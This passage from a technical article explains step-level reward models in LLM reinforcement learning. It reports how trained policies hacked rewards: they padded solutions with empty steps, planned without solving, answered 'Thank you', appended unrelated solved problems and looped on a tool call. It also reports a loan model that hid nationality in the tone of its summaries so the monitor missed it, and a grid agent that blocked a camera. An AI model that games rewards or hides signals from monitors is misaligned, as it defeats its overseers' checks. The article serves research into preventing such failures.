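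The new information comes from the answer key and from the model that writes the continuations. If a learned reward model scores the endings instead of the answer key, the step scores include its mistakes. With the mistaken scores for Sydney and Canberra, averaging over many continuations would give "Sydney" a credit of +0.36, the same as an accurate critic would give.

An imperfect answer checker has a milder effect if its mistakes are random. Let v be the true chance of reaching a correct answer from a step, and let the checker pass correct answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. The expected step score is then

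$$t\,v + f\,(1-v) = f + (t-f)\,v$$

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a step that raises the true chance of a correct answer from 0.3 to 0.8 appears to raise it from 0.41 to 0.76. The step gets too little credit, but the credit has the right sign. If the checker always accepts one particular wrong answer, though, steps towards that answer get credit every time. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), describes this kind of step score as "anchored to the final target".

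Even a perfect answer key can't reveal the error of simplifying 16/64 by crossing out the sixes. Every sensible continuation still answers 1/4, which is correct, so the faulty step gets a perfect score. Hard scores, which count a step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds, are particularly likely to pass wrong steps. If the model recovers from a wrong step a quarter of the time, the step has a 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%, chance of passing with eight continuations. On a difficult problem, a correct step that leads to success only 5% of the time has a 66% chance of counting as wrong.

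Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured the consequences by training process reward models on labels from people, from a 72-billion-parameter language model acting as judge, and from continuations. They tested how well each model found the first wrong step in a solution. F1 here is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one. The last column shows how often the solution each model picked from eight had the right answer.

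| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | F1, average of four sets | F1, Omni-MATH | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 44.3 | 64.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 19.8 | 65.9% |

Continuations gave the worst results at finding mistakes, especially on the olympiad-level problems in Omni-MATH, but came first at picking solutions. The last column counts only final answers, so a reward model loses nothing there by accepting faulty reasoning that ends well. (A simple majority vote among the eight solutions did better than all three, at 66.2%.)

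Zhang and colleagues improved the labels by keeping only the solutions for which the judge and the continuations indicated the same location for the mistake. This left about 40% of the data, and a model trained on it found mistakes about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. The judge added an assessment of the step itself, which the continuations lacked.

### What the continuations cost

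*SCAN* (2025) names noise and heavy computation as the two main problems with continuation-based labels. The computation is heaviest when training samples new continuations for every update. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, measured how much computation this takes. They cut each solution at five points and sampled four continuations from each cut. Each segment's credit was the change in the estimated chance of a correct answer, and they added it to the usual GRPO credit for the whole solution.

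These continuations made up 91% of the tokens the model generated. If the cuts are evenly spaced, a continuation is on average about half as long as a full solution. Twenty continuations therefore use about as many tokens as ten full solutions for each solution the policy trains on, which is 10/11, or 91%, of the total.

In the main comparison, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on competition mathematics problems with a budget of 12.25 million generated tokens. That budget allowed 584 updates with standard GRPO and 50 with the dense reward. The dense reward was 1.5 percentage points ahead after equal numbers of updates, but it ended 14.3 points behind with equal tokens. At equal computing time, it was still 7.8 points behind. This gap was smaller because generating tokens in bulk takes less computing time than training on them.

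Using fewer continuations per cut narrowed the gap with standard GRPO. With one continuation per cut, the dense reward trailed by 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 points at equal training time. The team also trained with four versions of the dense reward for as long as standard GRPO took to use its whole token budget. None beat GRPO. The two best versions trailed by 1.1 points on average, and for one of them the difference could be chance.

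Replacing the continuations with a learned critic removes most of the extra computation. Singh and colleagues fitted a simple regression that predicts success from the policy's internal state. One version finished 0.7 points ahead of standard GRPO when both used the same number of tokens, but 0.7 points behind when both ran for the same amount of time, because fitting the regression took time.

VinePPO, an earlier method, had better results with continuations. It reached ordinary PPO's peak accuracy in as little as a third of the time and outperformed GRPO. It sampled nine continuations at every reasoning step and started from models already fine-tuned on the task, so the 2026 result may depend on the training recipe. The main comparisons behind the 2026 result also used small models with short solutions.

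In this study an answer key supplied the total, so the continuations could improve only the placement of credit. The only error the team found in the total came from the checker, which by default accepted the last number in a solution when the model hadn't put its answer in a box. During training, the models gradually stopped using boxes. A stricter checker ended this change without lowering accuracy. Grading the continuations with the lenient checker would have repeated its error.

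### Judging each step without credit from later ones

In ordinary training, an early step earns credit for every reward that follows. A policy can therefore learn to use an early step to make a later evaluation easier to fool. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. Their method, whose name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, removes the incentive by choosing each action a in state s only for its own reward:

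$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a\,\bigl[r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\bigr]$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward, and the approval r^A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what follows. Optimising this way is equivalent to setting the discount factor to zero, so the policy plans ahead only as far as the overseer does.

In the first experiment, a language model writes tests for a programming task and then writes code. A judge scores the tests for correctness but not for coverage, and the code's score is the share of those tests it passes. Suppose easy and thorough tests both get 1 from the judge, and the model's code passes all of the easy tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training uses the total score to train the test-writing step, so it favours easy tests, which lead to a total of 2.0 rather than 1.6. MONA trains that step on the judge's score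 alone, which is 1 either way, so the model gains nothing by making the tests easy. In the experiment, ordinary training led to easy tests and code that failed a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less of the training reward but wrote better code.

The second experiment used loan applications. The model first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, making the same financial facts sound more worrying for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor didn't detect this. Under MONA, changing the nationality on an application made little difference to the model's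 performance.

In both experiments, the two methods received the same rewards, so MONA's improvement came from ignoring some of the reward, not from new evidence about the steps.

The third experiment uses a small grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from the original team's neural-network runs. The agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training, while with MONA it never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

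That result used approval calculated from a policy already known to behave well. Heath replaced it with approval from a trained classifier. In the best run, the agent still didn't cheat, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath attributes the failure to too little training.

Approval must not come from sampled continuations, so the MONA paper rules out *Math-Shepherd*'s labels. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the policy again learned to hide signals in its summaries. The tone of the summaries influenced the frozen copy, and the resulting decisions earned high approval, so the step score once more reflected the faulty outcome reward.

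Training with MONA is unlikely to produce good strategies that the overseer can't recognise in advance. The paper's example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for current systems, where developers can still usually detect reward hacking and correct the reward.

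The method also can't fix a mistaken score for a single step. If a chat response counts as one step, the Sydney response still earns 0.9 and the Canberra response 0.5, so MONA trains the policy to answer Sydney. Smaller steps would help only if the overseer knew that Sydney was wrong.

### Correcting the labels of whole responses

Developers can also spend their effort on the total itself. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a small set of reliable labels to correct a much larger set of noisy ones. Each label marks one whole response as good (1) or bad (0). For every response, a small network estimates μ, the chance that an annotator marks it bad when it is good, and ν, the chance that an annotator marks it good when it is bad. The method then converts the observed label r into a corrected one:

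$$\hat r = \frac{r - \nu}{1 - \mu - \nu}$$

Suppose annotators mark the polished Sydney response good 30% of the time, and μ is 0.1. A label of 1 becomes 0.7/0.6 = 1.17 and a label of 0 becomes −0.3/0.6 = −0.5. The average over many annotators is 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0, which is the correct label for a false answer. The reward model's training loss makes the same correction.

The network uses the clean labels to estimate μ and ν, adjusting its estimates until the corrected labels match the clean ones on responses with similar text. It measures the mismatch by optimal transport, which is the smallest total change needed to turn one set of examples into the other. On one dataset, the scores explained 34.3% of the variation in the true labels when the error rates could differ between responses, but only 10.0% when the team used a single error rate for every response.

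Pan and colleagues kept 5% of each dataset's labels clean and randomly flipped some of the others, with a different probability for each response. They then trained two policies with GRPO against the resulting reward models. The table shows safety scores on three tests, where higher is safer. TrainRef, the strongest competing method, also uses the clean labels.

| Policy and test | Noisy labels, uncorrected | TrainRef | CleanRM |
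|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HarmBench | 0.665 | 0.749 | 0.794 |
| Qwen3-8B, FFT | 0.287 | 0.443 | 0.515 |
| Qwen3-8B, DAN | 0.595 | 0.678 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 0.522 | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, FFT | 0.399 | 0.559 | 0.582 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DAN | 0.463 | 0.540 | 0.575 |

CleanRM had the highest score on every test with both policies. The paper gives no error margins, but the improvement over uncorrected labels is at least 0.11 in every case. None of the reward models scored parts of responses, so the safer behaviour came from better total scores.

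However, the noise was simulated, and the "clean" labels were the datasets' own ratings. If those ratings consistently favour polish, the method treats that preference as correct. The correction also becomes fragile when nearly every annotator makes the same mistake. If ν for the Sydney response were 0.95 and μ were 0, a label of 1 would stay at 1, while each rare label of 0 would become −19. If ν were 1, the formula would divide by zero, and only the clean labels could reveal the error.

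Whether to correct whole-response labels or add step labels depends on the kind of error. An answer that is too long may have no faulty step to mark, so its total score has to change directly. For reasoning errors, step labels may be the better use of an expert's time. Lightman and colleagues point out that without an answer key, an expert already has to look for the first mistake to decide whether a solution is correct, so recording where that mistake is adds little work.

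## How models have exploited step-by-step scores

Step scores can correct a wrong total, but they also give a policy something new to exploit. If a process reward model gives each reasonable step about 0.6 and the policy receives the sum, a solution with 10 steps gets a reward of about 6, and the same solution padded to 20 steps gets about 12. The policy can double its reward without getting any better at the problem. Dividing a fixed score doesn't create this incentive, because extra steps increase the reward only if they raise the score of the whole response.

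### Summed scores and padding

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found that padding came to dominate the output of a 1.5-billion-parameter model they trained on math problems. A correct final answer earned 5 points, and a process reward model added up to 1 point for each step. Nine extra steps scoring 0.6 each would therefore add 5.4 points, more than a correct answer earned.

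One problem was to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The trained policy wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which contained no mathematics but scored 0.98 and 0.97. Later steps were an emoji or a single word, such as "nothing". Those scored 0.12 to 0.20, but they still added to the total, which reached 146.42. Each step could earn at most 1 point and the answer at most 5, so the response had at least 142 steps.

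The labels help explain why empty steps scored highly. The team labelled steps with *Math-Shepherd*'s hard scores, which mark a step as good if any sampled continuation from it reaches the correct answer. An empty step leaves the problem as solvable as before, so it gets a good label.

RED rewards each step by the change in the prefix score. This removes the incentive to pad a response with extra steps, because the intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are summed. If the score starts at zero and is 0.6 after every step, the first step receives 0.6 and every later step receives nothing, so the total is 0.6 whether the response has 10 steps or 20.

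Gao, Xu and colleagues used a variant called Delta, in which each step's reward is its score minus the next step's score. They left out the last step's score because the answer check already covers it. The step rewards then add up to the first step's score, which is at most 1. The reward-to-go from any step is that step's score plus the reward for the answer, so later padding doesn't increase it. But each step's reward depends on the next step, which the policy has not yet written, and this creates the same kind of distortion as in ABC and SCAR. Training favours a high-scoring step at every point, although only the first step's score affects the total. The distortion is small because a step's score is at most 1 and the reward for a correct answer is 5.

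Their other remedy, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero, so extra steps can never add reward. With a threshold of 0.8, a step scoring 0.95 gets 0 and a step scoring 0.5 gets −0.3.

| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Answer check | 30.6% |
| Answer check and summed step scores, after one pass | 11.2% |
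| Answer check and Clip | 30.3% |
| Answer check and Delta | 30.7% |
| Answer check, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

Clip and Delta prevented the damage, but in this experiment the step scores then improved results by less than one point over the answer check alone.

Simpler corrections for length did not work. The team added nonsense or repeated steps to correct solutions and compared the rewards before and after. With a fixed penalty per step, the padded version could still get the higher reward. If the penalty is 0.3, a padding step worth 0.6 still adds 0.3, and a penalty above 0.6 would discourage useful steps too. Normalising the reward by length also favoured some padded solutions that repeated the last sentence often enough.

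### Crediting the weakest step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found similar failures with a process reward model trained on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected. The model scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution. The previous best score was 56.5, so the failures can't be explained by the reward model being poor by the standards of the time.

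Summing affects which steps receive credit as well as how many steps the policy writes. The table follows one solution to a problem in their training data about rotating a complex number. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out. Each step's summed credit is its reward-to-go.

| Step | Score | Summed credit | PURE's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
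| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The reward model correctly gave negative scores to the wrong steps. But with summed credit, the policy learns to plan without solving, because training makes all three planning steps more likely and all six solving steps less likely, including steps 4 and 6, which scored well.

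The team's method, PURE, credits the weakest step instead. It starts from the way developers often use process reward models to choose among finished solutions, ranking each by its lowest step score. If step w has the lowest score, the return from step t is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w\end{cases}$$

Steps up to the weakest one share responsibility for it, and later steps receive nothing. In practice, PURE approximates this rule by giving low scores more weight:

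$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i$$

The policy receives the sum of these weighted scores, which approaches the lowest score as T approaches zero. The table uses T = 1, and even then the first wrong step gets the largest penalty. The main training runs used T = 0.1, which gives steps scoring 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7 a total of 0.21. Adding ten more steps that score 0.9 leaves the total at 0.21. PURE therefore changes the total reward as well as how it is divided among the steps.

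The team trained a 7-billion-parameter math model both ways. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five math benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. With PURE, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps using the same reward model.

### Three ways to avoid solving the problem

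Cheng and colleagues describe three patterns of exploitation, each with a different cause.

In the first exploit, the policy plans without solving. When asked to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, it wrote seven steps about which identities to use and never calculated anything. Assigning credit by summing the step scores causes this, as in the table.

In the second case, the policy puts its whole response in one step. The reward model treated a blank line as the end of a step, so the policy stopped writing blank lines. This happened when, to compare each response with others in its group, the team subtracted an average step reward from every step. Suppose two responses both earn 0.6 before the subtraction and the average is 0.1. A response with three steps keeps 0.3, while one with a single step keeps 0.5. In the paper's example, the single step also hid a mistake, giving the length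 of a triangle's median as √545 instead of 30. The team solved the one-step problem by subtracting a baseline that did not depend on the number of steps.

In the third, the policy does not attempt the problem and writes "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model reads from left to right, so a step's score can't depend on whether anything follows. A polite opening looks harmless and earns a high score even when it is the whole response. Crediting the weakest step doesn't help, because a response with one harmless step has no weak step.

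This third pattern appeared from training step 270 in the PURE run that used step scores alone. The reward from the step scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this kind of exploitation in every experiment that relied only on the process reward model, and concluded that PURE delays it but can't prevent it.

### What final-answer checks added

Cheng and colleagues fixed this by also checking final answers on about 800 of the 8,000 training problems, a check that a polite reply can't pass. Training then stayed stable, and average accuracy reached 53.3%. A policy trained on answer checks for all the problems reached 48.3%. The paper reports 49.3% for step scores alone, but the five benchmark scores it lists for that policy average 48.3%. All these figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't reflect any later collapse.

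Most of the gain from adding answer checks came from AMC23, a benchmark of only 40 problems, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%, or nine more correct answers. The other four benchmarks gained an average of 0.6 points. Gains of 2.0 and 3.0 points with two other starting models are better evidence that the checks helped.

Answer checks can fail too. In another run, the team doubled the weight of the step scores. Until step 360, the long, repetitive responses were all wrong, so the answer checks did not reward them. At step 361, some of them ended in correct answers and passed, and training collapsed by step 365. The team tried giving repetitive responses no reward even when the answer was correct, but the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

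### Counting steps instead of summing them

Policies can also exploit formulas other than a sum. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a reward model that writes a judgement of each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. They labelled its training data without answer keys, by majority vote over 16 separate verifications of each step. When they used this reward model in reinforcement learning, they found that the policy exploited it in three ways.

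The team calls the first pattern solution appending. In one example, the policy had to find how many minutes a walk would take. It answered 2.5 instead of 204, then added an unrelated matrix problem and solved it correctly. The reward model gave the response full marks. In runs with this pattern, the reward could reach its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps while accuracy on the benchmarks fell almost to zero. These runs used only the final verdict, so this error does not require dense rewards.

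The second pattern, step inflation, arose when the team added the share of correct steps to the reward:

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

Here n is the number of steps, k is the number judged correct, and y is 1 if the final verdict is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a solution has 19 steps and 3 are wrong. Adding 20 trivial correct steps raises the share of correct steps from 84% to 92% and the reward by 0.03. If every step is already correct, adding more does not raise the reward, so the formula mostly rewards hiding mistakes among easy steps.

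In the paper's example, the problem was to find the sum of all bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. After 80 training steps, the policy's solution took 19 steps. After 270 training steps, it took 39 steps to reach the same correct answer, 70. Converting the two numbers to base 10 took nine of those steps, up from two.

Step counts also grew under Selective Advantage, which gives no bonus for correct steps. This method assigns the whole solution's advantage to each step, then removes it from correct steps in failed solutions and wrong steps in successful ones. As solutions grew longer, the reward model detected fewer mistakes, so this filter had less effect.

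The third pattern, step reduction, is the reverse. An existing method, Global Step-Reward, divides each step's reward by the number of steps, then subtracts an average step reward from every step. The policy trained with it learned to put whole solutions in one step. The subtraction explains this better than the division does, and the same fault produced single-step solutions in Cheng's experiments. Rahman and colleagues attribute the pattern to the division, because one correct step earns 1/1 while a step in a longer solution earns only a fraction, but those fractions also add up to 1 if every step is correct.

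The team stopped solution appending by requiring each response to contain exactly one marked answer and one box, with nothing after the answer. It addressed inflation and reduction with penalties based on the number of steps.

With the format rules in place, training on the final verdict alone was stable and reached an average accuracy of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on answer keys. On three of those benchmarks, Selective Advantage reached 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the final verdict alone, and the reward that included the share of correct steps did worst of the four formulas. Step judgements could therefore still help once the team controlled the number of steps.

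### Failures outside mathematics

In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to make slide presentations with 14 tools. The reward for each action was the change it made in the presentation's quality, plus 0.01 if it succeeded or minus 0.02 if it failed. The changes in quality sum to the overall improvement, so the model can't be rewarded twice for the same improvement, but it can accumulate success bonuses by repeating actions that succeed.

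After 200 training steps, the model scored 0.724 for quality, up from 0.544, and completed 46 of 48 test tasks. By step 1,000, it called the same tool on all 35 turns and made no slides. Calls to this tool, which reviews the presentation, always count as successful, even when there is nothing to review. The model earned 0.01 for each call, or 0.35 in total.

Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam describe their reward as potential-based shaping, which can't change the best policy. That is true of the reward for changes in quality, but not of the bonus. But a presentation as good as those at step 200 would have earned at least twice as much reward as the loop, so the bonus alone doesn't explain the collapse. Using the review tool carried no risk of a penalty, and training had no KL penalty. The training algorithm also compared only two responses at a time and rescaled the difference between their rewards,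 so a lead of 0.01 counted as much as a lead of 1.

The evidence from database queries is weaker. Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-SQL*, trained one model to select the relevant columns of a database and then write a query using them. The sparse reward required an exact match with a set of columns that had already led to correct queries. The dense reward gave partial credit:

$$r = \text{coverage} - 0.5 \times \text{noise}$$

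Coverage is the share of a successful column set that the model selected, and noise is the share of the model's selection that appears in no successful set. If a query needs four columns and the model finds three, it earns 0.75, although the query may be impossible to write without the fourth. A model can also exploit the formula by selecting every column from every successful set, which earns full marks even when the query needs fewer.

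The whole system answered 63.6% of test questions correctly before this training. It reached 65.3% with the sparse reward but fell to 62.1% with the dense one. Chen and colleagues suggest that reward hacking may be the cause, but column selection improved by 0.8 points under the dense reward. Their other explanation is that, for much of training, the frequent partial credit produced updates about twice as large for column selection as for query writing. In a shared model, those updates could have damaged query writing without any reward hacking.

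### How common these failures are

One run can prove that a failure is possible, but none of these papers estimates how often it happens across training set-ups. Researchers are more likely to report a dramatic collapse than an uneventful run, and those who propose a remedy have a reason to feature the method that failed.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists reasoning without solving, too few steps and meaningless repetition as common forms of reward hacking. But for this list it cites the papers by Cheng's team and by Gao, Xu and colleagues, so it is not independent evidence that these forms are common. All the failures described here also occurred in policies from the Qwen family with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and other models may fail more or less often.

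Cheng found that every training run using only step scores led to exploitation. This is the closest result to an estimate of how often exploitation happens, but it covers only one team's reward model and training recipe.

### When step rewards trained stably

In a controlled comparison, Zhao, Cao and Hu (October 2026) found that step rewards both helped and harmed in the same task. For *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, they trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. One language model scored each turn, and a different one helped to score the finished work. They trained one policy on the final score alone, one with turn scores at a constant weight, and one with a turn-score weight that fell to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50.

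| Training | Overall score | Score on fine cuts | Runs cut off unfinished | Tool calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% | 61 |
| Final score only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% | 52 |
| Turn scores, constant weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% | 166 |
| Turn scores, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% | 100 |

With a constant weight, the turn scores kept rising after update 30 while the final score fell. The policy kept inspecting footage and calling tools until it ran out of turns. Summing can't have caused this, because each turn's credit came from its own score, compared with other runs at the same turn. The turn scores encouraged useful habits such as looking at the footage, but did too little to encourage stopping and delivering the work.

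Reducing the weight to zero kept much of the early benefit. Most of the gain came from fine cuts, the longest task, where runs most often mixed good and bad turns and a single final score is least informative. On the three shorter tasks, the policy trained this way averaged 0.568, barely above the 0.559 for the policy trained on the final score alone. Zhao and colleagues chose when to reduce the weight after seeing the constant-weight run fail, so another task might need a different schedule.

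Other stable methods limit the reward from step scores relative to the reward for the outcome. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two responses and explain the choice. A correct choice earns 1, plus a bonus of at most 1 if the explanation matches a human critique. A wrong choice earns nothing, so a good explanation can't make up for it. For two starting models, this worked better than rewarding the choice alone.

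The team measured the match with F1 because recall, the share of the human's points that the model mentions, tended to cause reward hacking. Listing more criticisms can raise recall but never lower it. F1 also takes into account the share of the model's points that match the human's. If a human makes 4 points and the model makes 12, including all 4, recall is 1 but F1 is 0.5.

*Cliff* (2026) rewards the valid part of a solution up to its first mistake and turns such limits into two conditions. Every correct solution must earn more than any incorrect one, and a wrong solution must not earn more by making its valid part longer. Suppose each token of a correct solution earns 1, each valid token of a wrong one earns λ, and the method subtracts 0.05 from every token's reward. Correct solutions are typically about 0.3 times the maximum length, so the first condition holds if λ is below 0.3. But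 at λ = 0.2, each extra valid token in a wrong solution adds 0.15 to its reward. The second condition therefore requires λ to be at most 0.05, and λ is zero in the main experiments.

The second condition has a drawback, because a wrong solution that gets further before its first mistake may contain better reasoning. Rewarding that progress helps only if the judge can distinguish real reasoning from padding.
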